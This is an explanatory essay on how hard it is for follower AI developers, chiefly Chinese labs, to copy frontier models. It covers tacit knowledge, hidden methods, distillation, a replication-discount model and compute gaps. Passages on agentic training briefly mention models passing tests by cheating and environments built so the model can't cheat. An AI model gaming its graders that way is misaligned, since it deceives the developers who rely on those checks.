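# Limits on copying frontier AI: tacit engineering knowledge and hidden methods

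## What a follower has to reproduce, and what it can see

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. Making one takes chips, electricity, a great deal of money, and know-how, meaning everything else a developer must be able to do to turn those resources into a working model. The leader is the developer that reaches a capability first, a follower is one that tries to reach it later, and the lag is the time between the leader reaching it and the follower reaching it. The leader has already shown what works, but whether copying it is easy, as people often say, depends on what there is to copy and how much of it anyone outside the leading companies can see.

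In late 2026 the leaders are American, and the followers in most of this debate are Chinese companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, with 65 points, and OpenAI, Google and Meta also rank above every Chinese developer. The best Chinese model on the index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47 points. No Chinese model made the top 20 of the overall user-vote ranking on the website Arena in 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from November.

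### From raw text to a product

Developers differ in the details and the stages overlap, but the order of work is roughly the same everywhere.

Building a model starts with data preparation. A developer collects material such as web pages, books and computer code, removes duplicates and junk, and chooses the mixture, including how much code to use relative to prose and which sources to repeat. Some of the text is synthetic data generated by other models. The raw material is partly visible to a follower, since the public web is the same for everyone, and a few projects, including Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, publish their whole recipe. The leading companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't see their filters, their mixture, or the data they have bought or commissioned.

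Developers also run small experiments. They train many little models, change one thing at a time, and check whether an improvement survives as the models get bigger, because an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. This testing is expensive. Experiments take most of the compute (processing power) that AI companies pay for, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry. Companies mostly publish the ideas that worked, if they publish any. DeepSeek, for example, has published two well-known ones, multi-head latent attention, which cuts the memory a model needs while it generates text, and group relative policy optimization, a training method that scores several answers to one question against each other. The longer list of ideas that failed mostly stays inside the company. This puts followers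 at a disadvantage, because the leader spent much of its money finding out what doesn't work.

Pretraining comes next. It is the first and longest training stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. The developer spreads the work over thousands of chips, which have to stay synchronized for weeks or months. Chips fail, connections stall, and the loss (the number that measures how badly the model predicts) sometimes jumps for no obvious reason, and somebody has to decide what to do. If the developer releases the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, an outsider can read the model's size and architecture from the files. With a closed model, an outsider can only estimate them. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. It gives a figure ten times as large for OpenAI's o1, the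 closed model that came before R1, but labels that figure speculative.

Public information about pretraining has been shrinking for years. In Schneider and Hauser's interview *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (2024), Shawn Wang, one of the podcast's hosts, complained that outsiders knew less and less about the big developers' work and still didn't know the size of GPT-4. One exception is a set of internal training curves that OpenAI published in November 2026, according to Elbadil's Arabic news report *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), as part of a call for a shared measure of progress across the industry. Such curves show a run going well, but not how to keep it on track.

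A freshly pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet much use for anything else. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools, partly through imitation of example answers and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes an attempt, a grader scores it, and training strengthens whatever scored well. An outsider can see more of this stage than of any earlier one, because it produces behaviour that anyone with an account can observe by questioning the model. The example answers and graders remain hidden. The reasoning trace, which is the intermediate text a model writes while working towards an answer, is often hidden too, and many providers show customers only a summary of it.

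Agentic training applies the same trial and error to multi-step tasks. It needs reinforcement-learning environments, each of which is a set of tasks, tools and an automatic grader. A typical environment contains a broken software project, the tools to edit and run it, and tests that check whether the repair worked. Outsiders can watch the finished agent repair a project, but they can't see which environments the developer trained it in or how the developer kept it from passing the tests by cheating. Epoch AI expects that followers will have to set up environments and run this training themselves, however much they borrow from the leaders' outputs. The secrecy may be incomplete, though, since ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists training on the same environments as the US companies, at lower cost, among the ways Chinese developers keep up.

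The last stage is serving, which means running the model for customers, and a follower can see the prices and limits that vendors publish for it. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a technical blog's summary of the vendors' own pages, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $40 per million of output, with room for a million tokens in one request and 128,000 in the reply. Prices are poor evidence of what a model costs to run. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went on sale at $2 and $10 with the price due to double at the end of November, and there was no reason to think its running costs would double too. Speed is a better clue. Epoch AI infers from how fast OpenAI's "mini" models run that they may have several times fewer parameters than the models they derive from. But customers never find out how a company packs many users' requests onto its chips,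 or how many chips it needs for that.

Visibility is also lopsided. Most Chinese developers release their best models for anyone to download, as 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* points out, so the leaders can take a follower's model apart at leisure while the follower gets a text box. (Not every follower is so generous: Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, from November 2026, is closed.)

### Skill, secrets, organisations and weights

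A follower that can't do something may lack any of several different things, and the term "know-how" is loose enough to cover most of them.

The oldest idea here is tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowing*, Michael Polanyi (1962), a chemist turned philosopher, starts with a cyclist who keeps his balance without knowing how, or with a wrong idea of how. When we exercise a skill, we attend to the whole and rely on many small acts that we can't report. Skills can be taught, but Polanyi argues that the instructions always leave a gap. The pupil closes it by intelligent effort, and in doing so discovers something the teacher wasn't able to tell. Polanyi's example of a medical student is perhaps more useful here. She can learn the symptoms of every disease from a textbook, but that knowledge is useless until she has learnt to apply it at the bedside.

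An AI engineer who sees the loss jump in the third week of a training run, and can tell whether to wait or go back to an earlier saved copy of the model, is much like the experienced doctor. Some of that judgement could go into a manual. Wang seems to have had this kind of judgement in mind when he told Schneider that training extremely large models draws on "hard-won expertise" in managing clusters of chips.

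In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins, who came to the subject by studying how scientists learned to build a laser, thinks that the term covers three different things. Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken perhaps because nobody realised the learner needed to hear it, or because somebody is keeping it secret. People could describe it if they took the trouble, according to the publisher's summary of his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to ride a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge comes from sharing the life of a group, and Collins foresees no way to spell it out. The three usually occur together. On his account, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but it can't judge how far a loaf may stray from the ideal and still be acceptable. AI engineering has little use for somatic knowledge. Most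 of its tacit knowledge is probably relational, with a collective element in the shared sense of which results to trust.

Collins counts secrets as tacit knowledge, which is reasonable from the learner's position, because the learner needs contact with someone who knows, whatever the reason the knowledge isn't shared. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, finds the line between tacit and explicit knowledge ambiguous in such cases. But that reason matters for copying, so it is better to treat secrets separately. A concealed method is a technique that could be written down and used by others, but that its owner keeps secret. Tacit knowledge, in the narrower sense that excludes secrets, is skill that its holders have not written down, or could not fully write down, and that passes mainly through practice and contact.

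OpenAI concealed GPT-4's architecture, but the programmer George Hotz said on the Latent Space podcast that the model was a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the network process each token. Such a model is easier to describe than to run. Fanelli estimated that one of the rumoured size would fill the memory of 43 Nvidia H100 chips.

An organisation can also know how to do something that none of its members could do alone. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, a paper on how firms learn, say this ability lies in the links between people, including their knowledge of who knows what. Each piece of the knowledge may still be written down somewhere. Fanelli made a similar point about AI. A big training run needs algorithm experts, systems engineers and hardware people, so someone who leaves OpenAI with a brilliant idea may lack the rest of the team needed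 to use it. His example was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI and whose Claude had by then matched GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4. Anthropic now heads the Artificial Analysis index, so it has since built or hired whatever it was missing.

A follower who has a model's weights can use its capabilities while knowing almost nothing about how its developer trained it. Anyone who downloads DeepSeek-R1, for example, has a model that can work through hard mathematics. They need chips and compatible code to run it, but having the weights doesn't enable them to build its successor.

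The distinctions matter because these kinds of knowledge spread in different ways. A concealed method can leak in a minute, and its owner can't make it secret again. Asked how the big developers' ideas get out, Wang answered "San Francisco parties". Tacit knowledge can't leak like that, because it isn't written down and its holder can't pass it on just by talking. But a follower can relearn it by running clusters until its own engineers have made the same mistakes, or can hire people who made them elsewhere. Secrecy therefore protects a concealed method for as long as everybody keeps quiet. It does much less to protect a skill, because how soon a follower gains one depends mainly on how long the relearning takes and whether the right people are willing to move.

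### Learning from the leader's outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used the word for something quite specific. A network that classifies images gives a probability to every possible answer, and even the tiny probabilities are informative: a picture of a BMW has very little chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a far better chance of that than of passing for a carrot. The student trains on the whole set. To make the small values count, the method turns the network's raw scores z into probabilities q with an adjustable temperature T:

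qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A higher temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly over the answers. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors. Hinton and colleagues also tried removing every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they adjusted a single number in the network, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

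Customers of a closed language model usually get finished text, not the full set of probabilities, so what people now call distillation is a cruder method in which the teacher model writes many answers and the student model trains on them. Epoch AI considers the label inaccurate but the technique a follower's most promising one. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, though the student's size limits how much it can learn. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students; a student model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude. Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese developers reject the wider belief that distillation explains their progress.

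A company that distils another company's model gets some of its behaviour but none of the graders, environments or cluster software that produced it. A ChinaTalk article uses the term "drafting" instead, after cyclists who save effort by riding behind others, because distillation is only one of the ways a follower gains from the leader's position. Followers also benefit from efficiency gains the leader has already proven, blog posts about promising techniques, and theft. The article estimates China's lag at six to seven months with all this help and 13 to 14 months without it.

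A follower can gain from any of this only if it understands what it sees. Cohen and Levinthal use the term absorptive capacity for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, and that it grows as a by-product of the firm's own research. Part of their evidence comes from studies of individual learners, including one in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than beginners did. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, testimony to a US Senate committee, makes a similar point about countries, which find it hard to absorb foreign innovations without the tacit knowledge of the place that produced them. So a follower can't simply stop its own research and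 wait for the leader's results, because some of the experiments it would like to skip teach its staff how to understand those results.

### The replication discount

The replication discount, D, is the share of the leader's cost that a follower saves by coming second:

D = 1 − (follower's cost / leader's cost)

The cost of producing a model has three parts. Search covers the experiments, including failed ones, that find out what works. Infrastructure covers building the systems that training runs on. The final run is the training that produces the model. The figures below are invented and only illustrate how the parts interact.

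| Invented example | Search | Infrastructure | Final run | Total | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 | – |
| Follower skips three quarters of the search | 15 | 20 | 20 | 55 | 45% |
| Hidden methods force it to repeat 60% of the search | 36 | 20 | 20 | 76 | 24% |
| Its infrastructure also costs a quarter more | 36 | 25 | 20 | 81 | 19% |

Hidden methods raise the follower's search costs, and each additional tenth of the leader's search that it has to repeat reduces its savings by six percentage points. A lack of tacit knowledge can also raise search costs, but it raises infrastructure costs too, because inexperienced engineers build things twice. In this example, a follower that knew all the leader's methods on the first day would save only 60%, because it would still have to build its systems and pay for the final run. A follower that repeats 60% of the search and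 spends 44 on infrastructure saves nothing. Distillation might also reduce the cost of the final run, which the table keeps at 20 throughout.

A follower's lower costs also don't guarantee a short lag. Epoch AI gives the example of a follower that understands a new model's methods as soon as the model comes out. The follower still has to start a training run, which might take three months, and the leader keeps advancing in the meantime.

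## The case that know-how keeps followers behind

No follower knows all of a leader's methods on the day a new model comes out. On one view it never learns most of them except by doing the work again, and that is why it stays behind. Few people hold every part of this view. In its strongest form it goes like this:

1. A developer needs know-how as well as chips and money to reach the frontier.
2. Much of that know-how is tacit or concealed.
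3. A follower can't work it out from a model's outputs.
4. The leaders publish less about their methods than they used to, and show customers less of how their models reach an answer.
5. Therefore a follower has to repeat much of the leader's search, and loses much of the replication discount.

The conclusion is that repeating the search is expensive, but a follower with enough money could pay for it and keep up. Followers would lag for longer only if they were short of something the search uses up. Chinese companies do seem to be short of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. But because experiments run on chips, a follower with plenty of chips could repeat a search quickly, so this explanation conflicts less with explanations based on chips than it seems to.

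### What a secret is worth

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in his 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*, that within a few years algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. This is a very bold claim, and it holds only if AI companies keep the breakthroughs secret. He thought they were doing that very badly.

The numbers rest on a trend. Aschenbrenner put the improvement in compute efficiency at about half an order of magnitude a year, before counting other gains. At that rate, methods that are t years ahead of a rival's are worth this factor in compute:

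10^(0.5t)

A one-year advantage is worth a factor of about 3 in compute, roughly what he thought export controls added to Chinese companies' compute costs. A two-year advantage is worth a factor of 10, and a four-year advantage 100. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year, a slightly faster rate that would bring the factor to 10 after 20 months. On either estimate, a follower whose methods are six months old needs only about twice the leader's compute to match it. Leaders get the equivalent of a tenfold larger cluster only if they keep their methods secret for at least a year and a half.

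Aschenbrenner also argued that a company without the next method would be stuck, however many chips it had. Developers were running out of text to train on, so he expected that more compute alone would soon stop producing better models. He guessed that the next method would involve reinforcement learning or synthetic data, and OpenAI did use reinforcement learning to build o1, the first reasoning model. But several other developers had reasoning models within months, as Epoch AI points out, and some of them used several times less training compute.

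Aschenbrenner could reply that he expected a short lag, because he also predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. But a short lag isn't evidence of a leak, since the followers may have found the method themselves once o1 had shown that it was worth looking for. The reply also makes his claim hard to test, because he could count a growing lag as support and explain a short one by leaks.

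### A few lines of code

In 2024 John Schulman, who then led post-training at OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he thought being good at post-training would give a company some protection from its rivals. He said the work is complex and requires many skilled people and "a lot of tacit knowledge and organizational knowledge," so a newcomer couldn't set up such an operation quickly.

*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, lists "tacit knowledge for training" among the things China may want to steal, along with algorithms, model weights and chips. Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, doesn't claim that a lack of this knowledge explains why Chinese models trail. He argues for its value using an example from chipmaking. An extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits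 on chips, is hard to build even from stolen designs, and keeping it running takes decades of experience that teams of engineers carry in their heads. Andrea and Mauro Gilli have made a similar argument about advanced weapons. Mistakes in training a model may be easier to recover from, though. A failed run wastes money, but engineers can copy software perfectly and try again the same day, which they can't do with a precision mirror.

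At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei said that many of the industry's algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code," which suggests that they are not tacit knowledge. He was asking for government help against industrial espionage, so he had a reason to stress how easy they are to steal. But others describe the secrets similarly. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, some fit in a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Aschenbrenner thought that many could be passed on in a short conversation.

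If Amodei is right, the leaders do conceal valuable methods, but much of the value isn't tacit. A company that already has a working training system can use a few lines of code without a long apprenticeship. The lines are presumably worth $100 million because they save compute and took many failed experiments to find, and a thief would get the savings without having to run the experiments.

A company can have both secrets and skill, and RAND lists people's knowledge, code and documents as places where insights are held. If the leaders' advantage is mostly secrets, followers will catch up in jumps, each after a leak or a rediscovery, and the leaders should spend on security. If it is mostly skill, followers will catch up gradually, and the leaders should worry more about who resigns. Lohn addresses both possibilities by recommending mandatory cybersecurity standards and visa policies that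 attract and keep foreign researchers.

Companies may be able to protect even small secrets. Aschenbrenner gives the example of quantitative trading firms, where people told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, but the firms keep their advantage. He thought that only dozens of people at an AI company needed the details of any one breakthrough. By his account, thousands across the industry had access to the most important ones at the time.

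### What the outputs leave out

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (February 2026) why a follower can't get everything from a rival model's answers. The best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning. Most of the compute goes into generating the model's own attempts, and another model's attempts can't replace them because the training has to strengthen or weaken behaviors of the model being trained. This is why Epoch AI expects followers to run the training themselves.

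Training on a better model's answers still helps at the start, but Lambert's later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, describes this as the beginning of a long process, in which the developer generates and filters more data and then refines the model with reinforcement learning. Even choosing the teacher, the model whose answers are used, takes experiments. The leading fully open projects have had trouble updating their recipes to use the strongest models, and often a smaller, unexpected model is the best teacher.

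*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a June 2026 blog post, lists the usual bottlenecks in reinforcement learning. A developer needs varied environments that the model can't cheat and graders that make few mistakes, and has to correct for attempts made by a slightly out-of-date copy of the model. Very little of this shows in the finished model's answers.

But neither writer concludes that Chinese companies are stuck. Lambert thinks their published research shows excellent infrastructure for reinforcement learning, and the June post argues that losing access to Western models wouldn't harm that work much. Toner (2026), in testimony to a US Senate committee, calls Chinese AI scientists and engineers "genuinely innovative" and considers distillation far from the only reason they follow so fast. This evidence counts against explaining the lag by know-how. Lohn puts Chinese models about half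 a year behind the leading American ones. If followers learn so little from outputs, companies this close must already have most of the know-how, whether they worked it out themselves, hired people who had it or stole it.

Leading developers have sometimes said that copying outputs helps followers considerably. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that distillation allows foreign developers to overcome the advantage that export controls protect. Schulman said in 2024 that copying another model's outputs "catches you up to a large extent," though he was talking about smaller companies getting started, and reinforcement learning has since become a larger part of the work. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He thinks the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot and MiniMax,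 which might come to 150 to 400 billion tokens, could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

Part of this disagreement disappears if one separates know-how from capability. A follower that only wants a behaviour it can get by imitating outputs doesn't need to know the method behind them. Hiding the method therefore keeps a follower behind only if the outputs also fail to pass on the capability. This seems most likely in long tasks with tools, where imitation is only a first step.

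### Less to read

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the leading companies had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier and had then stopped. He expected much larger differences between companies, between countries, and between closed and open models as a result. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also say that algorithmic insights increasingly stay unpublished for commercial reasons. They add that many years of private research could widen the gap between public knowledge and the state of the art. However, they are discussing rogue developers during a worldwide moratorium, and they don't apply the idea to Chinese companies today.

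Leaders also show their customers less. Google at first let users see Gemini's reasoning traces but quickly hid them, and Lambert thinks it probably feared distillation. A leader can also decline to sell a model at all. When Lohn testified in April 2026, outsiders couldn't try Anthropic's new model Mythos, and he remarked that China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. Epoch AI thinks followers would struggle to keep up through distillation if leaders kept their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers.

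Followers can still learn from each other's published work when the leaders keep their methods secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a case in which the groups capable of frontier research neither publish nor leak their methods. Everyone else would have to rely on open-source work, which the paper puts perhaps several months behind the frontier. That gap is small for such thorough secrecy, but it could widen later if open projects themselves depend on leaks.

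Followers' budgets are some of the better evidence that they repeat the leaders' search for methods that work. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they still have to search even though they can watch the leaders. But the figures don't separate experiments that repeat the leaders' work from experiments that try something new.

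### What the case predicts

If know-how keeps followers behind, their lag should grow as the leaders publish less. The leaders began publishing less years ago, but by the spring of 2026 the lag hadn't clearly grown, since Epoch AI still described it as roughly constant for open models. Some Chinese insiders think the gap may be widening, including Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, and Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance researcher, in Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*. But American companies have also been building enormous data centres, which could widen the gap regardless of what anyone publishes.

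Lags should also be larger in agentic work than in exam-style tests. A follower can find plenty of mathematics problems with known answers and plenty of models to learn from, but it has to build or buy the environments for long tasks. Lambert's observations fit this only in part. In February 2026 he thought no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 at agentic work, but he expected the difference to shrink over the next few months. He also cites CritPt, a benchmark of physics problems, as an area where American companies are far ahead. Perhaps followers are slow at whatever is new, and agentic tasks are fairly new. Testing these explanations would require comparing how long followers took to catch up on each kind of task after the leaders first did well on it.

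Finally, a thief who takes only files should gain little. Aschenbrenner thought the weights of GPT-4 wouldn't do much for China without the recipe behind them. He made an exception for a future model that could do AI research, because the thief could use it to work on the missing know-how. But stolen training code could be very useful to a competent rival if Amodei is right about the few lines of code. If a company stole a leader's code and matched its models within months, that would be evidence for the value of secrets and against the importance of tacit knowledge. Lohn expects stolen files to become more useful, because companies are now writing down what their engineers know so that AI agents can use it.

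## The cases that know-how spreads quickly and that chips matter more

Two groups doubt that know-how keeps followers behind, and they disagree with each other. Some think ideas about building AI get out within months, or that competent rivals rediscover them, so a leader's methods don't protect its lead for long. Others think chips decide who leads. They can accept that ideas spread, because a leader with ten times the compute can use those ideas too.

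### How ideas get out

Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a research scientist at the Army Cyber Institute, argues confidently in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that AI know-how spreads quickly, which he calls "idea fluidity". He contrasts AI with the atomic bomb. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for nearly a century, yet only nine countries have built a bomb, because enriched uranium and precision equipment are scarce and governments can withhold them. AI chips are commercial products sold around the world, and he thinks export controls on them leak. Papers and open-weight models also spread the ideas across borders in great detail. He estimates that open-weight models are only three months behind the best ones, compared with the half year Lohn gave for Chinese models.

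His examples are less convincing for the newest methods. He names the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), chain-of-thought reasoning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers had published all three by 2022, and Aschenbrenner says the leading companies stopped publishing at about that time. Dotterrer also cites the leak of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023. Volunteers produced improved variants within weeks, and a Google engineer wrote in an internal memo, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI," meaning that neither company had anything to protect it from rivals. But the volunteers were modifying a finished model, which is much easier than training one from scratch.

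Ideas also spread without being published. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, made the same point as Wang about San Francisco parties around the end of 2024, in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. He thought a guest could leave one with a method that let them do far more with their chips. Researchers also carry ideas with them when they change jobs, though this may matter less for Chinese companies than people assume. According to the Modern War Institute essay, top researchers moved between countries less in 2022 than in 2019. Nearly all of the roughly 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's R1 paper studied at Chinese universities, and almost half had studied only in China. If DeepSeek caught up without hiring many people from the leading companies, it probably rebuilt much of the know-how from papers and its own experiments.

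Knowing that something can be done also helps a follower. In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive tried to explain why several companies' coding models had become good at about the same time. He listed better reasoning, user feedback and more data, then added that "once you know something's possible, it's much easier to go do it with vigor." A follower can skip part of the search, because it can put its people and chips into a problem without worrying that it has no solution. But a leader can hide its success for a while. According to the same conversation, OpenAI had GPT-4 for about eight months before releasing it, and almost nobody outside the company knew.

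A small team of academics came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, while knowing only the outline of its design. According to Epoch AI, they built their rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. DeepMind didn't publish AlphaFold 2's exact architecture and training methods until the day the team's own paper came out. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and it used perhaps half the training compute. The ten-point gap could reflect missing know-how or the smaller training run.

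AI agents may speed up this sort of rebuilding. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (August 2026) describes Faraday, an agent that learns to reproduce figures from scientific papers by filling in details the papers leave vague, and suggests that the same skill could help an agent design its own experiments. But one of the tests used papers whose results Faraday's developers expected to reproduce in under eight hours on eight chips, far less computing than a frontier training run requires. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) predicts that AI will make software much easier to copy, partly because a model can rewrite a program from a high-level description. A follower would still need the program or a description of it, and a customer of a closed model has neither for the system that trained it.

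### Liang Wenfeng's two claims

DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention in May 2024. That July, a Chinese interviewer who thought others might copy it quickly asked Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, how the company could protect itself if it gave its innovations away. Liang replied, as translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, that with disruptive technologies "moats created by closed source are temporary," and that even OpenAI's secrecy couldn't stop others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's own moat was its team, whose members accumulate know-how and form an organisation that can innovate.

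Liang's remarks on whether know-how protects a company are consistent. Secrecy protects a particular method only until rivals learn it or find it for themselves, but the team can go on to produce the next one. Multi-head latent attention began when a young researcher reviewed how attention mechanisms (the part of a model that relates words to one another) had developed, and thought of an alternative. A team then spent months getting it to work. A rival who reads the paper can skip those months but doesn't get the practice the team gained from them.

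How well a team protects a lead depends on how quickly it finds new methods compared with how quickly rivals copy them. Suppose it finds a valuable new method every six months and its rivals take four months to copy each one. Each advantage is temporary, but the team is ahead for four months out of every six. If the rivals could copy a method in two weeks, the same team would have almost no protection.

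Later in the interview, Liang said there are no secrets in technology, but copying it takes time and money. He said Nvidia's graphics cards, for example, are easy to copy in theory, but a newcomer has to build a team from scratch and catch up with the next generation, so Nvidia's moat stays wide.

Events have partly supported Liang's claim about secrecy. By April 2025 the performance gap between OpenAI and its competitors had narrowed, and Fortune (2025) reported that this made it harder for OpenAI to justify keeping everything closed. But Liang expected the United States to keep its advantage in capability for now, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which cites minutes of an investor meeting that were leaked in July 2026. He also said at the meeting that DeepSeek consisted of ordinary people whose strength was teamwork.

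### What the receiving company has to know

I​n fact, Liang's interview helps the defenders of know-how more than it helps people who think know-how spreads easily.

He told the interviewer that the big Chinese internet companies had much higher model costs than DeepSeek, although ByteDance and Tencent were very profitable and could read the same papers. He said Chinese companies lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. He was praising his own company, which is a reason to discount this a little. But if know-how spread within months, DeepSeek's richer competitors should have had it too.

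Research on ordinary companies suggests why know-how might not transfer easily. In the model set out in *From Individual to Social Imitation* (2026), an organisation that blindly borrows pieces of knowledge from a whole community never does better than one that copies a single successful neighbour, because the borrower can't tell whether a piece fits the rest of what it does. The model isn't meant to represent the AI industry. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) similarly argues that skilled AI workers may struggle to adapt what they know to a new employer, because much of it depends on the setting in which they learnt it. This paper also concerns companies in general, and moving between frontier developers is probably easier than moving from a software company to a bank.

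Dotterrer grants that applied engineering is tacit and specific to an organisation, although he means the work of fitting a finished model to a military problem. In their ChinaTalk conversation, Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, asked Heim whether algorithmic improvements are recipes that anyone can copy or depend on tacit knowledge. Heim, like Lohn, thought tacit knowledge important in chipmaking, but said it may matter less in AI because the field is much younger. A young field leaves followers with fewer years of practice to catch up on, but it also gives them fewer textbooks to learn from.

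Know-how probably spreads fastest among companies that train large models themselves, because they can already judge what they hear.

### Why chips might decide

In April 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up for it by using theirs more efficiently. What matters, he argued, is whether a source of efficiency helps them more than it helps the leaders. If C is a company's compute and A is its compute efficiency, the leader's overall advantage is:

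(C_leader / C_follower) × (A_leader / A_follower)

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has to use it ten times as efficiently to match the leader. A new method that doubles the efficiency of both companies does not change this tenfold gap.

Ho considers three ways a follower might gain, one of which is to innovate faster. DeepSeek has excellent researchers, and a shortage of chips encourages a company to gamble on ideas that save compute, whereas a leader loses more money if a huge training run fails. But testing ideas takes compute, and some innovations, including the transformer, save more compute at larger scales. Junior researchers also earn more at the leading companies, around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Ho notes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, though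 he admits that their inventors may not have needed so much compute to think of them.

A follower could also replicate what the leaders have found. Ho accepts that this happens, as it did with reasoning models after o1, but he thinks it helps followers less than people assume because knowledge flows both ways. Leaders read academic papers and can study open models. Researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but many others leave universities for the richest companies. In a small example from the introduction to Liang's interview, Andrew Carr, who used to work at OpenAI, applied the training setup from a DeepSeek paper to his own models. Ho also cites an economic estimate that a company's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. He concedes that this isn't directly comparable, but the effect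 doesn't sound large enough to cancel a tenfold disadvantage.

People who think know-how spreads quickly tend to count only what reaches the follower. Ho's point that know-how flows both ways is a serious problem for them if the question is who leads, but less of one if the question is how long a follower takes to reach a fixed level of capability, because the leader's gains don't slow the follower down.

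Finally, a follower can train on a leader's outputs (distillation), which Ho thinks helps the follower much more than it helps the leader. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the savings in pretraining compute were severalfold on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and far larger on the MATH benchmark. Ho is suspicious of such a wide difference, so he looks at broader sets of tests. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method, so he treats a sixfold saving as an upper limit. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. From this limited evidence, he weakly guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, but not tenfold.

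Ho concludes that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold compute gap, although he doesn't rule it out, especially if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. Some Chinese insiders also stress chips. Dozens of Chinese AI researchers and investors held a closed meeting days after R1 came out and concluded that compute would remain a problem in the long run, according to notes translated by Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025). Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

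Heim explained that a chip shortage might get worse because a company with fewer chips runs fewer experiments and serves fewer users, so it learns less, earns less and can buy fewer chips for the next round. If AI agents take over more of the research, having ten times the compute will also be roughly like having ten times the staff. Miller was less sure that Chinese companies were short of chips at all. He noted that renting chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States in 2024, which could mean either that chips were plentiful or that few people wanted them.

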